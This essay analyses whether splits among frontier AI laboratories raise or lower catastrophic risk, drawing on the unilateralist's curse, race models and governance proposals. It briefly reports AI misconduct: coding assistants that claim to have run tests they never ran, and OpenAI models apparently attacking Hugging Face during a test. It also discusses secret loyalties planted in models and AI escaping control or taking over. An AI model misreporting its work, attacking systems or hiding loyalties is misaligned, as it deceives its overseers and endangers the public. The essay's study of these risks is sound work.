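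Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and the step is releasing the weights of a model that could help people make a biological weapon. The chance of a mistaken release is 5 per cent with one laboratory, about 23 per cent with five (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 79 per cent with thirty. The actors in this model all want what is best for everyone, so the risk rises with the number of laboratories even if their founders are conscientious.

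The figure for thirty depends on some strong assumptions, the first of which is that the actors judge independently. If thirty laboratories rely on the same tests and hire from the same few companies, many of them will make the same mistakes. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5 per cent however many there were. The true figure is presumably somewhere between 5 and 79 per cent. More independent judgements would push it up, which is awkward for people who welcome a split because it brings in people who think differently.

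The argument also requires that one act is enough and that every actor is capable of it. Releasing weights fits the first condition well, because nobody can recall them. A faulty chatbot fits it less well, because the company can withdraw it, though perhaps not before it has done some damage. A neolab without a powerful model doesn't meet the second condition, because it has nothing dangerous to release, so it shouldn't count towards *n* yet.

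Finally, *p* is the same for every laboratory in this example. Suppose there are already twelve capable laboratories, which gives a 46 per cent chance of a mistaken release. Adding a thirteenth that is equally careful raises this to 49 per cent, while adding one with a 30 per cent chance of making the mistake raises it to 62 per cent. Once there are a dozen laboratories, the risk therefore depends more on who runs the next one than on whether another is added.

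### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, the simplest of which is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if they still disagree afterwards, or if the evidence itself is dangerous.

An actor can also correct for the curse without coordinating with others. At an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than his own estimate. Likewise, a laboratory about to release a model should ask what it would mean if every other laboratory had decided against it. In one version of the mathematical model of the curse, a sole actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the value of the step to be above zero. If two actors could take the step, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error. If four could, each estimate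 should be above the typical error.

Failing that, actors can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can follow an existing law or convention, hold a majority vote, or act on their prediction of how a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove most of the expected loss, because the outcome would then depend on one person's judgement rather than that of the most optimistic of five.

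A company with a chief executive already has something like the tallest-person rule, since one person decides for the group. Suppose five senior researchers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a release. If they work in one laboratory and one of them decides, the risk of a wrongful release is 5 per cent. If they vote, at least three must be wrong, and the risk falls to about 0.1 per cent. If they found five separate laboratories, any one of them can make the release, and the risk rises to 23 per cent. The split is dangerous here because it removes the procedure that bound them to a single decision.

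That procedure might have been bad, though. If one unchecked chief executive has a 30 per cent chance of making the mistake, five careful laboratories are safer than his one laboratory, even with the curse.

### When one person can sound the alarm

The same mathematics can favour having more actors. If a release needed the consent of all five laboratories, all five would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is about one in three million. But a veto also lets one overly pessimistic actor block something good. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give vetoes at the United Nations Security Council as an example. In any case, laboratories don't normally have a veto over one another's releases.

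Separate laboratories can expose a danger, however, and one warning may be enough. Suppose every laboratory uses a safety test with the same hidden flaw, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw and publishing it. A single laboratory would probably miss it, but with five, the chance that at least one publishes it is 67 per cent. Coxon's resignation had a similar effect. Within days, the leaders of rival laboratories agreed that it was time to slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He didn't need his own laboratory to do this, so some of the benefit of exposure comes from individuals who are free to speak, and a single large laboratory could allow that too.

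Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may simply remember the lone actors who turned out to be right, and that scholars in the past were too deferential. For AI, a good average record among lone actors would not be very reassuring if one of the failures could be permanent.

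### Agreements and small safety teams

An agreement that needs every company to comply is more likely to fail as more companies join. If each company independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent for five companies and 21 per cent for thirty. Compliance also gets harder to check, because the number of pairs of companies inspecting each other rises from one with two companies to 435 with thirty.

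Coxon suggested a fairly small agreement, although Fortune (2026) complained that he did not say what should be done. He told WIRED that OpenAI and Anthropic could begin with limits on AI that improves itself. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he also posted that pacing agreements between American laboratories had become more viable because of "warning shots" such as the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face during a test. An agreement is much easier to reach between two companies than among thirty, which supports the case against a split. However, only laboratories capable of the dangerous step need to take part, and one outside inspector could visit thirty companies so that they would not have to inspect each other.

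Gonzales reports that Anthropic wants legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate. A law can bind a company that would never have agreed to coordinate voluntarily. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the country most optimistic about a risky step is the most likely to allow it. Coxon doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race.

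The claim that a split would spread safety staff too thinly is plausible, but it is the hardest to test. Thirty safety researchers in one laboratory can specialize, with some testing for dangerous abilities, some attacking the safeguards and others studying how the model reaches its answers. If they were spread evenly over ten companies, each team of three would have to do all of this work, and one resignation would remove a third of the team. The smallest workable team depends on the company, since a laboratory with a weak model has less to test.

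Some of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers regrouped at Anthropic, so the group did not scatter that thinly. More colleagues would not have fixed the shortage of computing power that Leike complained of, so size was not their only problem. Large teams have not earned companies good marks so far. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, gave both OpenAI and Anthropic a D+ for existential safety in its summer 2026 index, Gonzales notes.

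Staff at different companies can also act together. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees across the frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter gives a three-person team some political support, but the team still has only three people to test its own company's next model.

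## The case that a split lowers risk

A laboratory far enough ahead to stop and fix a dangerous model can also use a working one however it likes. People who welcome a split tend to worry more about how the laboratory would use the working model. They argue that rivals limit what any one laboratory can do with its power and have good reasons to expose its mistakes. Some add that turmoil slows the leader down. The argument about power is the strongest of these, and the argument about delay is the weakest.

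### Rivals as a check on power

Forethought describes how merging the West's AGI projects into one would concentrate power. The single project would have the chips, money and staff now divided among several companies. Without competitors to take its customers, it could also keep its best model for itself, leaving everyone else to trade, argue and defend themselves with much weaker tools.

A single project would probably also grow closer to the government. Ten laboratories each get a small share of the president's limited attention, while a single project could get all of it. The project would gain resources unrelated to AI, and it and the government would become less independent of each other.

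The most alarming possibility is a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency in a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Suppose an executive has a few engineers train one into a model that behaves normally in every test, and the army, the police and the tax office start using it. A coup normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems do enough of their work, the executive no longer needs those people. Rival laboratories could win a lot of business by finding a secret loyalty in a competitor's model, but they would need to examine the model closely, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to let them.

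Concentrated power would be a worry even if the person holding it had good intentions. Someone who has to persuade customers, colleagues and voters soon hears about it when he behaves badly, and suffers if he ignores them, but overwhelming power would let him ignore them without consequence. Even if he stayed kind, everyone else would live well only as long as he wanted them to, which many people would regard as a form of servitude.

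A government could require a single project to sell access or keep its distance from officials. Forethought objects that such rules are less durable than competitive pressure. A company that must sell its best model to survive will keep selling it, but a project that sells only because of a regulation may stop once it is powerful enough to ignore the regulator.

All of this depends on the rivals being close behind. If the leader automates its own research and pulls far ahead, a dozen weaker companies can't restrain it. Forethought suggests, as one remedy, making the leader sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would shorten its lead, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a careful laboratory to have time to pause.

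Having several laboratories may also be a poor check on the government they all operate under. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let its models be used in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left room for surveillance of US citizens. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal might have held, though the government might also have tried to take control of the company.

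Rival laboratories therefore protect people better from an ambitious chief executive than from an ambitious president. A president who wants a compliant laboratory needs only one, and each new laboratory gives him another to ask. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the outcome depends on the most willing laboratory. He would find it harder to recruit a laboratory under another government, but a split at an American company usually produces another American company.

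The dispute at least happened in public, so everyone could see that a leading laboratory considered some military uses unacceptable. The same disagreement inside a single project might have ended with a quiet resignation.

### Competing to look safer

Anthropic has popularised the phrase "race to the top" for the hope that a laboratory can succeed by being safe and so push its competitors to be safe too. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, called for such a race at a technology conference, as City AM reported in *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. Forethought thinks competition could lead companies to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. It could also lead them to build safer products, but only if customers want safety and can tell which products are safer.

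Customers can sometimes push AI companies to make their models more trustworthy. If a coding assistant deletes a company's files, or claims to have run a test that it never ran, the company will notice and may switch to a competitor. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes OpenAI and Anthropic struggling with untrustworthy models that neither company wanted. Once one finds a fix, the other will be under pressure to find one quickly.

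But competition for customers is best at fixing the faults that annoy them, and many of the worst dangers don't annoy them until it is too late. Someone who wants help with his tax return can't tell whether the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen. He also has little reason to pay extra for a model that wouldn't, because the pathogen would threaten everyone and his purchase would barely change the risk. A secret loyalty is even harder to notice, since the model would give him excellent service.

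Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates which decisions the public can and can't reward. In the days after the company refused the Pentagon, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Some of that may have been publicity, but a refusal to help with surveillance is easy to understand and to like. At about the same time, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Few people choosing an app are likely to have read the clause in its revised policy that promises a delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

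A race to the top can also be slow. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, as the LessWrong essay points out. If a single careless release could do permanent damage, improvement at most companies is little comfort. The essay argues that competition needs to be combined with a minimum standard for everyone, set by regulation.

Regulators could reward the precautions that customers can't see, but they would need the results of danger tests, reports of accidents, and some knowledge of the models a company uses internally before it releases them. Amodei thinks legislation should begin by requiring this kind of transparency, so that lawmakers have evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* doubts that such a gradual approach fits his view of how soon catastrophe could come.

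Companies may leave things out when they report on themselves, so it helps if outsiders can work inside them. In late 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let evaluators do this, which the blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, cautiously described as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". How much this helps depends on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish what they find.

Competitors also need to see one another's precautions. Charbel-Raphael writes in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* that Anthropic's policy commits it to match a competitor's efforts to reduce risk from highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it does. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, he accused Anthropic of "defecting" because it had not announced even a short, symbolic pause. Anthropic did take steps to pause some training that summer, but if a company pauses without telling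 anyone, its competitors can't follow its example.

Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarises a mathematical model of this problem in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. Two companies do research that raises the chance of a disaster, which would permanently wipe out both companies' profits. If they can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that neither would want to change alone. However, each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. The model supports the hope that rivals can restrain themselves, but only if they can monitor each other closely.

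### How much time turmoil buys

A laboratory in a leadership fight probably gets less done. If that laboratory is ahead of the others, the first very dangerous model may arrive later, which would give everyone else more time to prepare.

But the time gained can't be longer than the leader's lead. Suppose the leader would finish such a model in 12 months and the runner-up in 18. If turmoil delays the leader by three months, the model arrives in month 15. The world gains three months, and the lead shrinks from six months to three. If turmoil delays the leader by nine months, the runner-up finishes first in month 18, so the world gains only six. And if people who left the leader help the runner-up finish in month 11, the model arrives a month earlier than it would have without the turmoil.

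Each month that turmoil delays the leading laboratory also shortens its lead by a month. A careful leader might have used that time for safety work later, when it had the dangerous model to study and knew much better what needed fixing, whereas a reckless leader would have wasted it. Turmoil therefore helps most when it strikes a reckless laboratory with a long lead, but nobody can arrange for that to happen.

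The length of these delays is hard to judge, and there seems to be no good public estimate of how far the 2023 crisis set OpenAI back. OpenAI settled the fight within days and stayed among the leaders, so the immediate delay was probably short. The later departures may have slowed it more, though some of them strengthened Anthropic.

Deliberate pauses offer a rough comparison. OpenAI remained competitive after pausing for a few weeks in August 2026. Three months later, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and was three points behind on another. Anthropic had also paused some work, so this is not a clean test of what happens when one company stops alone.

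Someone also has to use the time well. Anthropic had held back a chatbot of its own before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a race began anyway, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The release of ChatGPT alerted regulators to the danger, so governments did little with the months before it.

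The best argument for wanting more time now comes from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks developers should probably slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. Putting these in place is a lot of work, and a company whose managers are fighting over who is in charge is badly placed to do it. Governments and other laboratories could use a delay caused by that turmoil to do some of the work, but the delay wouldn't give them a reason to do it.

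Employees can also try to slow a company by resigning. The writer Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and opposes it. Zvi summarises Alexander's objection in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, people may have to rely on the companies that take the danger most seriously, and those companies and their staff are the ones who would stop under SURA.

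Zvi replies that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's resignation partly supports him, but its effect on rival laboratories came from the publicity. Losing one recent recruit can hardly have delayed Anthropic's next model. People who want resignations to make AI safer should probably care more about what a departing researcher says in public than about how much work he leaves unfinished.

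### Who wants AI spread more widely, and why

Alexander's fallback, Plan C, is for safety-minded companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use the lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects this plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that in practice it is the same as a crude plan for American dominance, because in both, people who are sure they are the good guys hurry to get ahead of the bad guys. He holds this view with only "medium confidence".

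EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises Buterin's argument that Plan C needs the front-runner to stay in control under great pressure and to be able to align a very powerful system. If several laboratories adopt the plan, each may see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. They would then be in another race, with each claiming to protect the public. Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, but was more worried about carelessness, while Buterin fears a small group making everyone's decisions.

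Buterin (2023) does not think competition for profit is enough to fix this. He argues in *My techno-optimism* that people have to choose which technologies to develop, because maximising profit won't automatically lead to the right ones. He wants as many people as possible to have defensive tools, and has suggested physically dividing a model's weights between countries so that no single organisation has them all.

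Buterin also supports leaving some abilities out of AI models. In October 2026 he backed a decision by the Chinese company Moonshot AI to omit advanced hacking skills from the training data of its Kimi 3.1 model, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (2026). He considers it much less serious to restrict what a model can do than to restrict who may use it. He fears that restricting access could make people second-, third- or fourth-class citizens according to their nationality and credentials.

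Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more concerned about culture and democracy. In a speech at the United Nations in June 2026, he predicted that AI would soon mediate all our interaction with the digital world. He said that control of it by a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would be "very dangerous" for linguistic diversity, democracy and human rights. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes his alternative, Project Tapestry. Each country would keep its own data and help train a shared global model by exchanging only weights. This would spread control and ownership, but many contributors would rely on one model, so a hidden fault could affect them all.

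LeCun is also the most dismissive of the danger. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reported that in November 2026 he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers" so that governments would ban open models and leave Amodei in control. LeCun compared this to Ottoman restrictions on printing in Arabic script, though that history is less clear-cut than he suggested. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and had called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He has long complained that once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or cut them off. He could be right about that even if LeCun is right about his motives.

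Some people who favour dispersal have an obvious interest in it. In a Wall Street Journal article, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and warned against leaving superintelligence to a handful of institutions. Gazetteer SF's *Asshole shrugged* replied that Meta is one of the powerful institutions he warned about, and that it is spending more than $65 million to fight state AI regulation. A balance among a few giant companies might suit Meta and still leave most people with little say.

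The technologist Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, is closest to Forethought in treating concentrated power as the greatest risk. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are already much safer than one, and that open-weight models add further safety by giving defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He would also like developers to use their AIs to check each other's.

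His two steps carry different risks. Several closed laboratories can compete without giving anyone their weights, which provides some protection against a tyrant and still lets them cut off a terrorist. Open weights spread power much further, but a laboratory that releases them can no longer cut anyone off. For now, the most dangerous hacking skills seem to be in closed models. In a joint British and American government evaluation in July 2026, Moonshot's earlier open model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Yet Kimi K3 had already overtaken the best open model of the previous month. Moonshot's restraint with Kimi 3.1 protects people only until another company releases an equally capable model without similar restraint.

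Much of the disagreement over dispersal is about how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Forethought admits that a high enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh its concern about power, but it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. For someone who shares Christiano's much higher estimate, another capable laboratory could be one more place for an AI to escape human control.

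Some people who are very worried about extinction still want more laboratories. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose six authors include Kokotajlo, proposes making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. But it would also delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal, in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. A split at a laboratory adds competitors without such a deal, so the plan is a poor argument for welcoming a split on its own.

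## The case that the number of laboratories is not what matters

Either a single project or several laboratories could be safer, depending on how carefully they are run, so some people conclude that the number of laboratories is the wrong thing to argue about. Forethought leans against a single Western AGI project, but thinks the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than the choice between them.

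### Forethought's verdict

Forethought uses "centralising" to mean merging all the West's AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. It thinks this would probably make Western companies race each other less and would concentrate power, though it doesn't know how large either effect would be.

The paper reaches no conclusion on whether centralising would ease the race with China. Pooling American companies' chips might lengthen the US lead, but China might respond by merging its companies too, and a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop racing. The effect on theft is also unclear, because a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but China would probably put more effort into trying.

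Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad". That guess depends partly on its view that governments could regulate away much of the harm from racing between Western companies. It admits that this view could be wrong, because good rules are hard to write for a danger this new. It holds more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

It advises working to make whichever arrangement comes about a good one. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by a few people with great influence over the government, or an accountable body that has to share access to its models. Several projects could face rules that waste their safety staff's time and prevent nothing, or rules that reliably stop dangerous work. Better defences against theft and ways to keep secret loyalties out of models would help in every case. Both good versions depend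 on a competent US government, and a government that would run one project badly would probably regulate several badly too.

The verdict applies only loosely to a split, because much of Forethought's uncertainty is about how China would respond to an act of government, and China is unlikely to change its plans when a dozen researchers leave Google. It still makes sense to ask, as Forethought does, how hard the laboratories race, how well they guard their models, and who could expose wrongdoing. Its point about good and bad versions also applies. Forethought leans against a single project, but that conclusion carries over poorly, because a field with a dozen laboratories probably already has most of the protection that rivals can give.

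### One bad laboratory or one good one

A commenter on Forethought's note objected that it had missed an important argument for having fewer projects, and compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. If each draw carries, say, a 5 per cent risk of disaster, people should draw as few times as they can, and more projects mean more draws even if nobody is racing. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, where the trouble comes from actors who disagree about whether a step is wise, because a disaster could happen here even if everyone agreed.

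The commenter used similar reasoning about theft, with made-up numbers. Suppose a hacker has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a single project's model. If there are three projects, he has to divide his efforts, and his chance against each might fall to 33 per cent. But his chance of stealing at least one model would be 70 per cent (1 − 0.67³).

Someone who appears to be one of the note's authors replied that one good laboratory might save the rest. It could find and share a reliable way to align powerful systems, or produce strong evidence that standard training methods make AI seek power, which would probably make every laboratory more careful. If it was both safe and profitable, its competitors would also lose an excuse for neglecting safety. The commenter doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets with their rivals, and thought that one misaligned system could do more harm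 than an aligned one could prevent.

The apparent author expected the good laboratory's influence to be by far the larger effect for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. After becoming more worried about racing, the same person wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. This is a guess from a comment thread, but if it is right, the number of laboratories does matter, and the best number is well below today's.

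Another reader of Forethought's note thought the number of laboratories would hardly matter if AI takeover were likely, or if the step from human-level to superhuman AI were small. Only the quality of the first project to get there would matter. Fragmentation would then matter only if it changed which laboratory came first or how carefully that laboratory worked.

### A calculation with invented numbers

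A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a catastrophe can happen in two independent ways: people lose control of an AI by accident, or somebody uses AI to seize power. Suppose also that all catastrophes are equally bad.

In one hypothetical case, a single project has a 5 per cent risk of an accident and a 6 per cent risk of a seizure of power. It avoids both with probability 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3 per cent, so the total risk is 10.7 per cent. In a second hypothetical case, five laboratories that monitor one another replace the single project, and this cuts the risk of a seizure to 1 per cent.

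| Arrangement | Accident risk at each laboratory | Risk of a seizure of power | Risk of any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 6% | 10.7% |
| Five laboratories, independent accidents | 2% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Five less careful laboratories, independent accidents | 3% | 1% | 15.0% |
| Five laboratories that fail only together | 2% | 1% | 3.0% |

Five independent laboratories, each with a 2 per cent accident risk, are together about as dangerous as the single project with its 5 per cent accident risk. At 3 per cent each, they are clearly more dangerous. If each were as careless as the single project, the total risk would be 23.4 per cent.

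But if the laboratories fail only together, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed test, having five adds no further chances of an accident. Even at a risk of 5 per cent each, the total would be only about 6 per cent. The last three rows of the table have the same number of laboratories, yet the total risk ranges from 3 to 15 per cent. Whether the split helps depends on how careful each laboratory is and how far their failures coincide.

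The calculation doesn't show that every laboratory should use the same test, because it holds each laboratory's accident risk fixed, and a second kind of test might lower that risk. It also assumes that one accident is enough for a catastrophe. If four sound laboratories could contain the fifth one's mistake, independent failures would be much less dangerous, which is roughly what the commenters disagreed about.

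With the same invented numbers, a split looks less favourable if it happens now. If twelve capable laboratories each have an independent 2 per cent risk of an accident, and the risk of a seizure is 1 per cent, the total risk is 22.3 per cent. A thirteenth, equally careful laboratory raises it to 23.9 per cent. Even if the newcomer removed all risk of a seizure, the total would be 23.1 per cent, because that risk was only 1 per cent to begin with. This calculation assumes that the others stay as careful as before when a new rival appears, which is doubtful if rivals hurry one another.

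### Centralising some things and not others

Some proposals aim for the safety of a single careful project while giving its leaders less power. One, from the discussion under Forethought's note, would divide the industry by stage of work. A single "Pre-Training Project" would pretrain models and check them for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access to them. The project could not sell anything, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend huge profits on lobbying. Western companies would not race to train the biggest model, because only the project could train it.

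Under this design, researchers could leave and found as many companies as they liked without adding to the number of organisations that can train a frontier model. The weakness is that the project would still be able to make AI agents that do AI research, so it might be the first to automate its own work. A secret loyalty planted during pretraining might also survive in every company's products. The person who proposed the design said more work was needed to see whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

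Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project run by several governments and modeled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, four countries that are essential to making advanced chips. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, though the project could hire existing companies to do the work.

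Training would therefore be centralised, but the founding countries would share control of it. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Releasing a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the US would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. Half the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights.

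The monopoly is meant to provide time, since a project with no close rival could pause for months at a crucial stage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds a reason to involve several governments. If AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might gain such a large advantage that it effectively became a world government. Corporate governance was not designed for political power, and a chief executive might start ignoring the board. In a coalition, the other governments could oppose a member that turned authoritarian.

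The veto makes Forethought's tentative support for this monopoly easier to reconcile with its lean against a single Western project. But the veto works only if the US accepts it and can't get around it later. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the proposal, the author concedes that the US might not accept the kill switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

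In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to companies and spreading their ownership by letting people and governments around the world buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom, who also co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, describes one version with a single company and another with several.

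In the single-company version, the government could help the chosen company buy its competitors, or make it harder for those competitors to get chips. Development would be centralised, while ownership, votes and perhaps data centres would be dispersed. With several companies, development would also be dispersed, much as it is now. Researchers who left to start a new frontier laboratory might need a licence in the single-company version, whereas with several companies they could simply compete.

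Bostrom thinks the right number of laboratories depends on where the main danger lies. If AGI is much like other technologies, competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers. If AGI could escape human control, the leading laboratory may need to pause, which is harder with rivals close behind.

Wide ownership might make other countries less inclined to race or to sabotage the project. It would also give a stake to some of the 95.8 per cent of the world's people whom an American government project would leave out. But the rich could buy most of the shares, and control can become concentrated again even when ownership is spread widely. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500. Shareholders who want quick profits may also be bad at keeping a pause in place.

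*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* collects other objections to the plan. China limits foreign investment, and even the US may be unable to credibly promise never to seize a company. Wei Dai objects that the plan would reward laboratory leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that governments don't currently tax people for increasing that risk, and that moral praise and blame are better suited to the problem. He presents the plan as a feasible stopgap, to be compared with other realistic options.

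All three designs put some decisions in one place, and people disagree about whether strict regulation already does the same. The commenter who compared AGI to an urn argued that if a regulator decides who may train which models, and how, the field is effectively centralised however many companies it has. The reply was that a field is centralised only when a single project does the pretraining, because that gives one organisation sole control of the technology. By the second definition, a field of a dozen laboratories that all need a regulator's permission is not centralised, but a thirteenth laboratory would still be much less worrying if the regulator could stop it.

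### Whether "it depends" is useful advice

An obvious objection to this position is that it gives no practical guidance. A researcher deciding whether to found a laboratory needs an answer, as does an official deciding whether to let two laboratories merge, and "it depends" can sound like a way to avoid giving one.

A commenter on Forethought's note offers a partial reply. The US president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to centralise AI, and hardly anyone else could influence them. They would leave the details to lower-level officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen. Preparing good suggestions for either outcome is therefore more useful than arguing about which is better.

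This also applies to splits. Outsiders can do little to stop a laboratory's leaders from falling out. But investors can refuse to fund a new laboratory until it has decent security, and the companies that rent it computing power can ask for the results of its danger tests. These steps would be worth taking whether splits are good or bad on average.

The reply is less helpful to the researcher and the official, because they have some control over the number of laboratories. They would have to judge how careful the new laboratory would be, whether its failures would coincide with those of existing laboratories, and how much concentrated power is left to break up. In the invented example, five independent laboratories were safer than one project only if each kept its accident risk below about 2 per cent. Nobody can measure a real laboratory's risk that precisely. The founder is also badly placed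 to estimate it, since people who start a laboratory because they distrust the existing ones will expect their own to be more careful.

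## Whether more competitors means less care

The calculation with twelve laboratories assumed that they would all stay as careful as before when a thirteenth appeared. People who fear a split expect the laboratories to become less careful. Most formal models of an AI race support this expectation, but they differ in how much each new rival matters, and in the best-known one a split can even make the race safer. There is much less evidence about how people behave in such a race.

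### A race that rewards cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

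A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The *e* stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. If *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which all the teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader has safety *s* and is ahead of the runner-up in capability by Δ. The runner-up has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's safe AI. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ because that is the chance that its own AI would be safe.

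The two options are equally good when *s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would overtake it. The leader wants to be as safe as possible and still win, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. For example, a team with a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the two teams disliked each other half as much (*e* = 0.5), the leader would choose 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40 per cent.

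The number of teams matters because it affects the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If *n* points land at random on a line of length μ, they divide it into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is at most *e*, the lead is never large enough for complete safety, and the leader's average safety is μ/((*n* + 1)*e*).

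With μ and *e* both equal to 1, average safety is one third for two teams and one sixth for five, so the risk of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. These figures agree with the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reproduce in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

### When teams know less

Real laboratories have only a rough idea of how capable their rivals are, and may not know how close they are to building a very powerful AI. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also model the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

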